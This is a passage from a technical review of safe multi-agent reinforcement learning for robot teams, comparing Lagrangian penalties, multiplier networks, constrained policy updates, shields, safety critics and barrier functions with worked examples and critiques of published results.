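If task performance is poor, extra novelty does not raise this minimum, so the agent has to improve its task performance first. The method raises the budget towards the novelty of the best recent episodes in which the team also beat its running level of performance.

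Son and colleagues tested EFXplorer in a narrow corridor that eight agents had to cross, four from each side. The reward depended on each agent's distance from its goal. Agents that simply headed for their goals collided and blocked the entrance. With EFXplorer, an agent ignored novel moves towards the walls but made a detour when others were in the way, even though this briefly took it further from its goal. Adding a fixed-weight novelty bonus to the reward worked at a weight of 0.1 but did worse at 0.02 and 1.

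Their tests also raise a question about E2C's choice of bonus. Rewarding novelty in an agent's own state worked better than rewarding novelty in its observations, which change whenever a teammate moves. A robot that stands still while others drive past can therefore earn a bonus for new observations without exploring. They also got better results with their own measure, which estimates how long it takes to get from one state to another, than with count-based or entropy bonuses. But they compared these bonuses inside EFXplorer and without a safety limit, so the ranking may not apply to E2C.

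EFXplorer limits the loss of task return but does not constrain safety. In the corridor, a collision counts against the agents only if it delays them, and a risky shortcut that saves time counts as an improvement. Son and colleagues leave combining exploration with safety constraints to future work.

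## Penalising violations during learning

Most safe learning methods, unlike EFXplorer, subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agents incur a cost. The right penalty size is hard to know in advance.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the size of the penalty during training. It combines a policy's expected total reward J<sub>r</sub> and expected total cost J<sub>c</sub> in one objective:

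$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Here d is the safety limit, and the Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward the agents should give up to avoid one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents run a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates J<sub>c</sub>.
2. The algorithm holds λ fixed and improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost.
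3. It raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers λ if the cost was below it.

With a step size η, the multiplier update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\}.$$

With η = 5 and a limit of 0.1, a batch that averages 0.3 collisions per shift raises λ by 1. MAPPO-Lagrangian and E2C both apply this method to teams.

Ideally, λ settles at the value where the best policy for the combined objective just meets the limit. In practice it often overshoots, because it is a running total of past excesses and keeps growing until the cost is back within the limit. A small invented model shows this overshoot. In each round the cost changes by 0.05 × (1 − λ), so it holds steady when λ is 1. Then λ changes by 5 × (cost − 0.1), and neither can fall below zero.

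| Round | Expected cost (limit 0.1) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

The cost peaks in round 3, but λ keeps rising until round 6, when it is twice as high as the robots need. They become so cautious that the cost falls to zero. Then λ falls back to zero too, and the violations start again.

The PID Lagrangian method applies a solution from control engineering to this problem. It makes the multiplier respond to the current violation and its trend as well as to the running total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates the disturbances driving the cost away from its target and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its formula.

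### Why one multiplier fails when risk is uneven

A steadier update does not help if the multiplier follows the wrong number. Suppose 90% of the robots' visits are to open floor, where the expected future cost is 0, and 10% are to the doorway, where it is 0.5. The limit is 0.1. The average is

$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 0.5=0.05,$$

which is half the limit. With η = 1, a single multiplier falls by 0.05 per update until it reaches zero, and the robots then train on reward alone. A multiplier for the doorway alone would rise by 0.4 per update, while one for the open floor would stay at zero.

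The operator could lower the overall limit to 0.01, which the robots would just meet by cutting the doorway's cost to 0.1. But they could also meet it by going to the doorway on 2% of visits instead of 10%, with each crossing as dangerous as before. A large single multiplier also discourages acceptable risks. If an aisle has an expected cost of 0.05, well within the limit, the multiplier still penalises the robots at the full rate for using it.

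### A multiplier for each state

A robot with continuous position and speed has infinitely many states, so an algorithm cannot store a multiplier for each. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained a neural network to output the multiplier for any state. This was the first multiplier network. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[V_r(s)-\lambda(s)\,(V_c(s)-d)\bigr],$$

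where V<sub>r</sub>(s) and V<sub>c</sub>(s) are the expected total reward and cost from state s.

At the solution, the multiplier is zero in states where the agent is safely within the limit and positive where the limit constrains it. Where no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows without bound. Ma and colleagues took a multiplier above 2 as a sign of such a state. In one test, the multiplier passed 2 when moving blocks hemmed the agent in. The agent turned round and waited, and the multiplier dropped after the blocks moved on.

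They compared the method with CPO and two single-multiplier methods on two navigation tasks with a limit of 10% unsafe actions. They counted an episode as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
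| | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

On Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian met the 10% limit on average but exceeded it in 47 of 100 episodes, which shows the weakness of relying on an average. The multiplier network's advantage is harder to measure because its agents were more cautious on average, which by itself makes dangerous episodes rarer, and because it used a different underlying learning algorithm. A fairer test would have tightened the other methods' limits until the average rates matched. The last column counts only episodes after training, so it doesn't measure violations during training.

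The lower returns are to be expected. If some policy is safe from every starting state, any policy that meets the limit from each starting state also meets it on average. The averaged limit therefore allows at least as many policies, so its best return is at least as high. Ma and colleagues also present a theorem that the state-wise version earns at least as much reward, but under these conditions that can hold only when the two versions earn the same reward.

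They acknowledge that training still oscillates, although they updated the multiplier network less often and started training it only once costs neared the limit. States that no policy can make safe add to the instability because their multipliers keep rising. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore capped the multiplier. They also replaced the discounted total cost with the worst violation on the path ahead, so that a single crash counts fully even if the rest of a long path is safe.

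### Steadying the multiplier network

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a multiplier produced by a network swings more than a single multiplier shared by all states. When training raises the multiplier at the doorway, the network also raises it in the safe aisle next to it. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, further training can erase the penalty there, much as the DQN agents stopped avoiding old catastrophes.

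The network also distorts the size of each update. Suppose it keeps its output positive with the common formula λ = ln(1 + e<sup>w</sup>), and training adjusts w. For the same violation, a small gradient step raises the multiplier about 7,500 times as much at λ = 2 as at λ = 0.01, so a multiplier that has fallen close to zero hardly rises when violations resume.

Their method, ALaM, changes both the policy's objective and the way the network learns. Let F(s) = V<sub>c</sub>(s) − d be the amount by which the expected cost from state s exceeds the limit. The policy maximises

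$$J_r(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{\max\{0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\}^2-\lambda(s)^2}{2\rho}\right],$$

where ρ is now a penalty factor, not a risk. If λ(s) is zero and the state is over the limit, the bracket reduces to the quadratic penalty ρF²/2. In general, the policy trains as if the weight on cost were max{0, λ + ρF}. At the doorway, with F = 0.4, λ = 0 and ρ = 5, that weight is 2 immediately, before the multiplier has moved at all.

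The same change steadies the small model above. If the cost responds to λ + 10 × (cost − 0.1) instead of λ alone, the cost peaks at 0.16 rather than 0.20, then settles near the limit without falling below 0.09.

The network then learns by regression, which means that it adjusts its output to reduce the squared distance to a target:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{\lambda(s)+\rho F(s),\,0\}$$

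The target is 2 for the doorway. For open floor, where the old multiplier is 0.3 and F = −0.1, the target is max{0.3 − 0.5, 0} = 0.

This update is closer to the older one than it seems. Where the target is above zero, the first regression step points in the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent on λF. The methods differ if the network takes several steps towards a fixed target. They also differ in safe states, where regression stops changing the output once it reaches zero, while gradient ascent keeps lowering w into the range where the multiplier barely responds to it. That difference may account for much of the benefit, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately.

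ALaM multiplies the penalty coefficient ρ by 1.01 whenever the root-mean-square violation over states exceeds 1/ρ. A larger ρ leaves less violation for a given change in the multiplier, but too large a value makes the gradients explode, so ALaM caps ρ at 5. Going from 1 to 5 takes 162 increases, so the penalty grows gradually.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and 4 million steps per run. The simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons, circle inside a boundary or run under a speed limit. The single-multiplier method and the original multiplier network both fluctuated widely. A PID update and a single multiplier with a quadratic penalty fluctuated less but often earned lower returns. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost over the last tenth of training. In the two tasks compared more closely, it also caused fewer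 violations during training than the original network. The results are learning curves and normalised averages, so an operator cannot tell from them how many violations to expect.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, kept the quadratic penalty but trained the network by gradient ascent. Costs fluctuated more and returns fell, so the penalty alone is not enough.

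Heatmaps of the learned multipliers look physically sensible. In the goal task, the multiplier around obstacles rose with the robot's speed, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. Inside the obstacles it fell with speed, because a faster robot leaves sooner. The original network gave nearly every position a high value at high speed. These maps support the method, but a multiplier measures how much more reward the robot could earn if the limit in that state were slightly looser, not the probability of harm. A dangerous corner that no good route passes can therefore have a multiplier of zero.

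Zhang and colleagues also prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that expected cost is a convex function of the policy in every state, so a weighted average of two policies never has a higher expected cost than the same weighted average of their expected costs. An ordinary obstacle can break this assumption. A robot can safely steer left or right of a shelf, but averaging the two actions drives it into the shelf. The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact best policy and that the network fits its target exactly. The proof therefore helps explain the design but does not guarantee convergence on a robot.

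### Limiting each policy update

Instead of correcting a penalty after each batch, CPO looks for the best new policy π′ that stays within the limit and close to the old policy π:

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \hat\Delta_r(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)+\hat\Delta_c(\pi')\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi',\pi)\le\delta$$

The two Δ̂ terms are the estimated changes in reward and cost. D̄<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the action probabilities change on average, and δ caps that change. The policies within the cap form the trust region, where estimates made from the old policy's data should still be accurate.

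MACPO extends the method to teams by updating the agents one after another. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the problem that each agent solves. The agent's reward estimate accounts for the agents that have already been updated. Its cost estimate covers only its own action in states that the team visited before the update, so MACPO relies on small steps to limit the effect of the other agents' changes.

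Li and Azizan (2024) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* that each agent's update changes which updates are safe for the others. Suppose the team's cost is 0.06, the limit is 0.1, and two robots each plan an update that would add 0.03. Either update alone is safe, but both together would raise the cost to 0.12.

Violations also occur for other reasons. The algorithm uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL term, then solves the resulting problem approximately. Zhao and colleagues report that MACPO's updates often become infeasible as a result. It then needs recovery steps, which can undo progress and waste data.

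Sampling error matters most when accidents are rare. If robots collide independently at a rate of 0.09 per shift, the estimate from 100 shifts has a standard error of 0.03, three times the gap between the true rate and a limit of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 3,600 shifts, and every update requires a new estimate.

Results differ on how well MACPO keeps costs within their limits. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, found that MACPO broke the limits on most of six speed-limited tasks, while MAPPO-Lagrangian did so occasionally on three. In Patel and Truong's tests on four of the same tasks, MACPO's final cost was far below the limit of 25 on three and 25.3 on the fourth. But its final returns on these tasks were about a third to two thirds of MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Since the cost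 comes from moving too fast, MACPO may have stayed safe largely because its robots had not learned to run.

### Dividing the penalty among agents

With several agents, the designer also has to decide which of them to penalise. If each robot has its own cost and multiplier, the penalty can fall on the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light unharmed but disrupts traffic, which endangers other cars later. At the doorway, robot A might push in and make robot B swerve into a shelf. If the cost counts only a robot's own impacts, B's multiplier rises and B learns to stay away, while A has no incentive to stop pushing in.

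A team cost with a single multiplier counts every accident, but penalises all the robots equally, whichever one caused it. Giving each robot its own multiplier makes no difference if the multipliers start at the same value and are updated from the team's total cost with the same step size, because they stay equal.

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, keep one multiplier and learn each agent's share of it. Agent i trains on

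$$r_i-N\lambda\,w_i\,c,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where N is the number of agents, c is the team cost and w<sub>i</sub> is the agent's share. The multiplier still follows the total cost. Equal shares give every agent the ordinary penalty λ.

Dividing responsibility for collisions unequally can prevent the deadlock that too high a multiplier causes. Suppose a loaded robot loses 3 units of reward by waiting at the doorway and an empty one loses 1, and each robot waits if its penalty for a collision exceeds its loss. With equal shares, each robot's penalty is the multiplier λ, so exactly one robot waits when λ is between 1 and 3, and both wait when it is above 3. If the loaded robot has a quarter of the responsibility and the empty one three quarters, their penalties are 0.5λ and 1.5λ, so exactly one waits when λ is between 0.67 and 6. A multiplier that swings during training is much more likely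 to stay in this wider range.

To learn the shares, the method copies the agents at a checkpoint, trains the copies for a few updates, measures the total reward, adjusts the shares to raise it and then discards the copies. On real robots, collisions in those trial runs would still be violations. In four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, learned shares raised total reward by up to 29% over equal shares or separate multipliers. Cao and colleagues used only three training seeds for three of the tasks and six for the fourth.

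SafeDiSTL splits the team's cost by how strongly each robot influenced it. Two robots meeting at a doorway may influence a collision equally, in which case comparing their influence cannot determine which should wait, but comparing what each would lose by waiting can. Zheng and colleagues also define cost as the deepest violation in an episode, so a second hit no worse than the first adds no cost. This definition suits tasks where a load should never touch an obstacle, but not those where the operator pays for every dent.

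### Costs between pairs of agents

When collisions involve two robots at a time, the team's cost is a sum over pairs. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses this structure to avoid learning about every joint action. Ten robots have millions of joint actions but only 45 pairs. One network, shared by all pairs, estimates each pair's future task reward and collision penalty.

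The agents then exchange messages about which actions work well together and choose the combination with the highest total of

$$Q_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,Q_{\text{cost}},$$

where Q<sub>cost</sub> is zero or negative. If one action scores 10 for the task and −5 for collisions, and another scores 9 and −1, the agents switch to the safer one when λ passes 0.25. To explore, the method adds noise to these shared scores before the agents exchange messages. They therefore try unusual actions in a coordinated way, not each at random.

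Each agent keeps its own multiplier, but all of them use the average. If one robot in ten has an accident that raises its multiplier by 1, the average rises by only 0.1. The accident therefore has little effect on that robot's own penalty, although the penalty still applies only where the network predicts a collision.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. After training, they set λ by hand and measured coverage and safety at each value. Their best settings matched or beat five other methods, including MAPPO-Lagrangian. With ten agents, MAPPO reached similar coverage at some settings but varied more. For three agents, the text reports 70–82% coverage with 93–99% safety, but the axis of the corresponding graph ends at about 50%, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

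A larger penalty did not always make the agents safer. When λ was 5 or higher, they avoided predicted collisions so erratically that they caused new ones. With almost no penalty, several agents chased the same landmark, which reduced both coverage and safety.

These tests do not show that the method can find a good multiplier by itself. The limit was zero collisions, and no policy can have fewer, so the Slater constant was zero and the convergence theorem did not apply. During training, each collision raised an agent's multiplier and nothing could lower it.

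### Warning other agents of danger

Patel and Truong's Co2PO combines a single multiplier with warnings between agents. Each agent has a hazard predictor, trained to estimate whether its own cost will exceed 0.1 at any of the next eight steps. If the predicted probability passes a threshold, the agent posts a message on a shared board. Other agents can use up to three messages when choosing their actions. The threshold adjusts so that agents post about 5% of the time.

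Co2PO's return was 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's on the four speed-limited tasks, but its cost exceeded the limit in 29–45% of evaluation episodes, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. By the paper's measure, Co2PO took 1.6–2.8 million of its 3 million training steps to become feasible. The average worst cost of 231 quoted earlier for Co2PO conflicts with the paper's results for individual tasks, which average 137. For MACPO, the earlier figure was 79, but the individual task results average 7.5, so MACPO may have been much safer during training than the earlier table suggests.

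An ablation helps separate the effect of the warnings from that of the early violations. Without the message board, the best return within the limit fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on another, about the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. Tolerating violations therefore did not improve the final return unless the agents could also warn one another. When the hazard predictor was not trained, the return on the second task fell to 566 and the final cost rose above the limit.

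The navigation tasks offer little support for Co2PO. On the easiest task, it scored 10 and MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 7.1, but HAPPO, which ignores cost, scored 13, and no method incurred any cost. On the two harder tasks, every method exceeded the cost limit in every evaluation episode.

### Penalties that come too late

Patel and Truong object that the usual penalties respond to violations only after they occur. With the multiplier update, if λ starts at zero, the excess costs must add up to at least λ\*/η before λ can reach λ\*. In the small model, that is 1/5 = 0.2 collisions above the limit. A larger step size reduces this amount but makes the swings worse.

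A designer can start with a high multiplier. In Patel and Truong's tests, MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 0.78 and Co2PO's at 0.1. MAPPO-Lagrangian also used a step size of 0.00001, so a cost 100 above the limit would raise the multiplier by only 0.001 per update. The multiplier therefore worked almost like a fixed penalty from the first episode, and MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost never rose above 4 on the speed-limited tasks. But it also learned more slowly at first, and a designer facing a new task would have to guess the right starting value.

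The high starting value worked where cost rose gradually with speed. On the two harder navigation tasks, where agents had to find out which places were dangerous, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost peaked at 116 and 127. A penalty does not discourage an action until the agent has learned that the action leads to a cost.

Another response is Co2PO's hazard predictor, which can predict a collision several steps ahead. But it needs a cost signal at every step, and it learns from costs that agents have already incurred, so it can make later collisions less likely but not the first. To prevent the first, the designer has to supply knowledge before training starts, for example through a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

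## Blocking dangerous actions before they are taken

A penalty changes what a policy prefers, but the robot still carries out whatever the policy picks. A filter works at a later point. The policy proposes an action, the filter estimates how dangerous that action is in the current state, and the robot carries it out only if the estimate is low enough:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\\ \text{fallback}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

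Here, a is the proposed action and δ is the highest risk the designer accepts for one decision. The fallback can be the safest action available, a fixed action such as braking, or a separate policy that takes over until the danger has passed.

Filters intervene often in risky states and rarely elsewhere. An untrained robot will often try to enter an occupied doorway, and the filter will stop it each time. On open floor, the filter has nothing to stop. Interventions at the doorway should become rare once the robot has learned to wait, so a rate that stays high warns that it may not have learned.

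### Shields computed from a model

A shield in the strict sense gets its risk estimates from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule, such as "no robot ever enters an occupied cell". Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard calculation. Before training starts, a program called a model checker computes the risk of every action in every state:

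$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{*}_{h-1}(s')$$

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and ρ\*<sub>h−1</sub>(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′ over the remaining h − 1 steps. An action therefore counts as dangerous only if no later behaviour can make up for it. In the braking example, the slow robot 3 metres from the shelf can speed up slightly at no risk, while every action available to the fast one has a risk of 1.

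The designer can apply these risk values before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the learning algorithm a list of allowed actions for the policy to choose from, so it requires an algorithm that accepts such lists. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if it is too risky. It works with any algorithm but can distort what the agent learns. Suppose the robot proposes to enter an occupied doorway, the shield makes it wait, and the algorithm records the harmless outcome as the result of entering. The robot may learn that entering is harmless, and it would then crash if someone removed the shield.

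Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields on two small grids, with five training runs per setting. On one grid, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping at each step. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually performed reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. On the other grid, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal. The model checker assumed the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary.

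These shields work only for small state spaces, because the model checker has to list every state. The designer can shrink the model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as what the robots are carrying.

The threshold also limits the risk of each decision, not the total risk over an episode. If a robot takes an independent 1% risk at each of 20 decisions in a shift, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%.

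### Shields that learn the model during training

An operator may know that a robot's wheels sometimes slip without knowing how often. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the designer supplies the possible next states for each action but not their probabilities. The agent counts the outcomes of its actions during training, and every 1,000 episodes the program re-estimates the probabilities and rebuilds the shield.

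Each estimate is an interval. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. Narrowing an interval can take a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, estimating one probability to within 0.05 with 99.9% confidence takes about 1,500 trials of the same action in the same state. Brorholt and colleagues mostly used a method that gives narrower intervals but no such guarantee.

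A robust shield blocks untested actions along with dangerous ones, and because blocked actions produce no data, this can keep the shield from improving. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent's random exploratory actions, 5% of its decisions, bypass the shield. When they confined exploration to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes on two of five tasks. Although bypassing the shield left exploratory actions unprotected during training, on most tasks the agent that did so committed about as many violations while learning as one whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with no shield generally committed more.

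The finished policies depend heavily on the lookahead h, the number of steps over which the shield adds up risk. In the gravity task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. In the crossroads task, it chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one that offers more reward, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The shield's risk limit was 5%, and the figures are averages over 100 training runs.

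| Lookahead | Gravity: return | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: return | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer gave no protection. Brorholt and colleagues describe the dangerous road as risky at every step, but most of the risk must come near the end. If it were spread evenly, it would reach about 32% within 75 steps, and the shield would have blocked the road.

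On the gravity task, an agent using a shield with the true probabilities achieved a return of 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield, the agent was about as safe but achieved less than half the return, which shows roughly how much return is lost when the probabilities are not known.

### Safety critics that reject actions

A safety critic can supply the risk estimate without any model, as the pessimistic critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues does. The policy samples an action, and the robot carries it out if the critic's risk estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise the policy samples another, up to 100 times. If none passes, the robot takes the sampled action with the lowest estimate.

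The threshold follows the agent's recent record:

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-F)$$

χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode, and F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous batch. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If F rises above χ, the threshold becomes negative. No probability can be that low, so the robot always takes the least risky of its proposals until its record improves.

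Blocking actions only helps if the critic can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few failures even with χ set to zero, because the critic's estimates were poor early in training. Average failures dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning of the task.

The method also chooses only among actions sampled from the policy. If the policy has become so concentrated on a bad action that only 1% of its samples are safe, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples will include no safe action.

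### Switching to a safety policy

A drone that is tipping over may need a sequence of corrections to reach safety, so the fallback has to be a policy rather than a single action. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert train a safety policy in simulation, then use it to protect a second policy as it learns to reach goals. They rely on the physics being the same everywhere, so that a policy trained to keep a drone level in one place can do so in another.

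The method measures danger as the number of steps the safety policy would need to return the system to a stable condition, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. If the system is too close to a physical limit, such as the end of a track, the method sets this number to its maximum.

The switch uses two thresholds. In a task where a cart balances a pole while moving to a target position, the safety policy takes over when the estimated recovery time exceeds 70 steps. It returns control only when the goal-seeking policy's proposed action would leave the estimate below 30. With a single threshold of 70, the goal-seeking policy would regain control at 69, while the pole was still leaning badly, and could undo the recovery at the next step. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose the gap between the thresholds because they trusted the goal-seeking policy less than the safety policy.

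Experiments on the pole task supported this choice. The cart failed often with both thresholds at 70, and with both at 30 it never failed but reached few of its goals. Thresholds of 70 and 30 gave the best compromise. On a simulated drone, however, equal thresholds were safest and a gap between them made the system less stable, so designers have to test the thresholds on each system.

While learning to reach goals, the agent made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps on the pole task and at most 7 in a million steps with the drone. Some runs had none. These counts leave out the pretraining, which took 2 million steps or more in a simulator that could start the system in any state.

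The protection lowered performance on the pole task, where the agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent without protection. Some goals were close to the ends of the track, and the safety policy kept the cart away from those areas. The drone's success rate was almost as high with protection as without it, but varied more between runs.

Every failure on the pole task with the 70/30 setting happened while the safety policy was in control. The switch had detected the danger, but too late for that policy to recover. In a typical failure, the networks' estimates of the danger differed widely beforehand, which suggests that pretraining had hardly covered those states. One pretrained safety policy allowed no mistakes in three training runs, and another allowed more than 25.

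### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes safety as a margin h(x), which is zero or more in the safe region and negative outside it. The state x includes speeds as well as positions. To stay in the region, the system must not use up its margin too fast:

$$\text{continuous time:}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,h(x)\qquad\qquad \text{discrete steps:}\quad h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

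The constant α is positive, and in the discrete version also below 1. Both versions of the inequality let the margin shrink quickly when it is large and hardly at all when it is small.

For a robot approaching a shelf, a suitable margin is the distance to the shelf minus the stopping distance. The slow robot is 3 metres away and needs 1 metre to stop, so its margin is 2 metres. With α = 0.3, the margin must be at least 1.4 metres after the next step, then 0.98, then 0.69. This lower limit approaches zero but never reaches it.

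For h to be a valid barrier function, every state in the safe region must have an available action that satisfies the inequality. This holds here because full braking reduces the distance to the shelf and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the margin does not change. The distance to the shelf alone would not work as h because it does not account for speed.

A filter based on a barrier function carries out the allowed action closest to the proposed one. It changes nothing far from the shelf, but closer to it, the filter reduces the acceleration slightly before hard braking becomes necessary. Finding the closest allowed action requires a model of how each action changes the state.

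For complicated systems, a neural network can learn the margin. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) note that a network with no error on its training data may still violate the inequality at states between the data points. They therefore divide the state space into boxes and compute bounds on the network's output and slope within each box. If the bounds cannot confirm the inequality, the program splits the box and checks again, and it adds data from the unconfirmed areas to the training set.

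The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable into 20 slices gives 400 boxes for two variables and 64 million for six. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a pendulum and a two-dimensional navigation task.

### Two robots at one doorway

The table shows what can happen when two robots meet at the doorway.

| | Robot B waits | Robot B enters |
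|---|---|---|
| **Robot A waits** | safe | safe |
| **Robot A enters** | safe | collision |

Suppose two robots each have their own filter. The robots will collide if both filters allow entry on the assumption that the other robot will wait. But if both filters block entry in case the other robot enters, neither robot gets through.

A central filter can check the robots' combined actions, but for ten robots with five actions each it has to consider 9,765,625 joint actions. It also has to receive information from every robot and send back decisions at each step.

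*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids both problems at run time by using contracts, which consist of one promise per agent. For example, B might promise never to enter while A is at the doorway. A may then enter or wait and B may only wait, so every combination of allowed actions is safe. Another contract can give B priority.

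Each agent's filter relies on the other agents keeping their promises, which could make the argument circular. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole contract at once, before training:

1. The program starts with every combination of an environment state and a record of the promises so far, and removes those in which an agent has broken its promise.
2. In each remaining state, it looks for a list of allowed actions for every agent such that any combination from the lists leads only to states still in the set.
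3. It removes the states that have no such lists, then repeats the search until nothing changes.

The contract is certified if the starting state is still in the set and the promises together imply the safety rule. At run time, ten robots with five actions each need at most 50 individual checks. But the checking before training still covers joint states and joint actions, so it grows with the size of the team.

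Some safe contracts are bad for the task, so the method also has to choose among them. During training, it favours the contract with the highest recent team reward and usually gives a bonus to those it has tried less. It switches only between episodes, because switching mid-episode could leave the team in a state that the new contract does not cover.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks with two or three learning agents. The search certified 22 of 12,001 candidate contracts for a line of cars and 390 of 4,097 for a foraging task. On three benchmarks, including a simulated warehouse, no set of separate worst-case filters could enforce the safety rule. On the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using separate filters, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team with a shield.

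A proof guarantees that the agents never break the safety rule, during training or afterwards, provided that the model captures every safety-relevant transition and each agent can work out its allowed actions from its own observations. Since the proof establishes safety, the reward curves measure how much performance the agents keep when limited to those actions. The rules are not always about physical harm. In the warehouse benchmark, for example, an empty robot breaks the rule if it fails to make way for one carrying a requested shelf.

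*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduced DGPPO, which needs no model of the dynamics and does not enumerate joint actions. Each agent learns a barrier function from what it observes nearby. The network can give distant agents a weight of zero, so the function's value need not jump when another agent comes into view, and the same function can serve teams of different sizes.

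For each state, the network estimates the smallest safety margin that the current policy will have at any later step. In safe states, this minimum automatically satisfies the barrier inequality because it can never fall as the team moves on and earlier states drop out of it. The argument requires a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, so the agents run extra episodes in which they take only their most likely actions. This doubles the data they need.

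DGPPO uses the inequality to train the policy and does not block actions. Where the inequality appears to hold, an update improves performance on the task. Where it fails, the update reduces the shortfall, and the weight on this reduction doubles halfway through training and again at three quarters. An agent can still take a dangerous action while it is learning, and the method sets no bound on how often.

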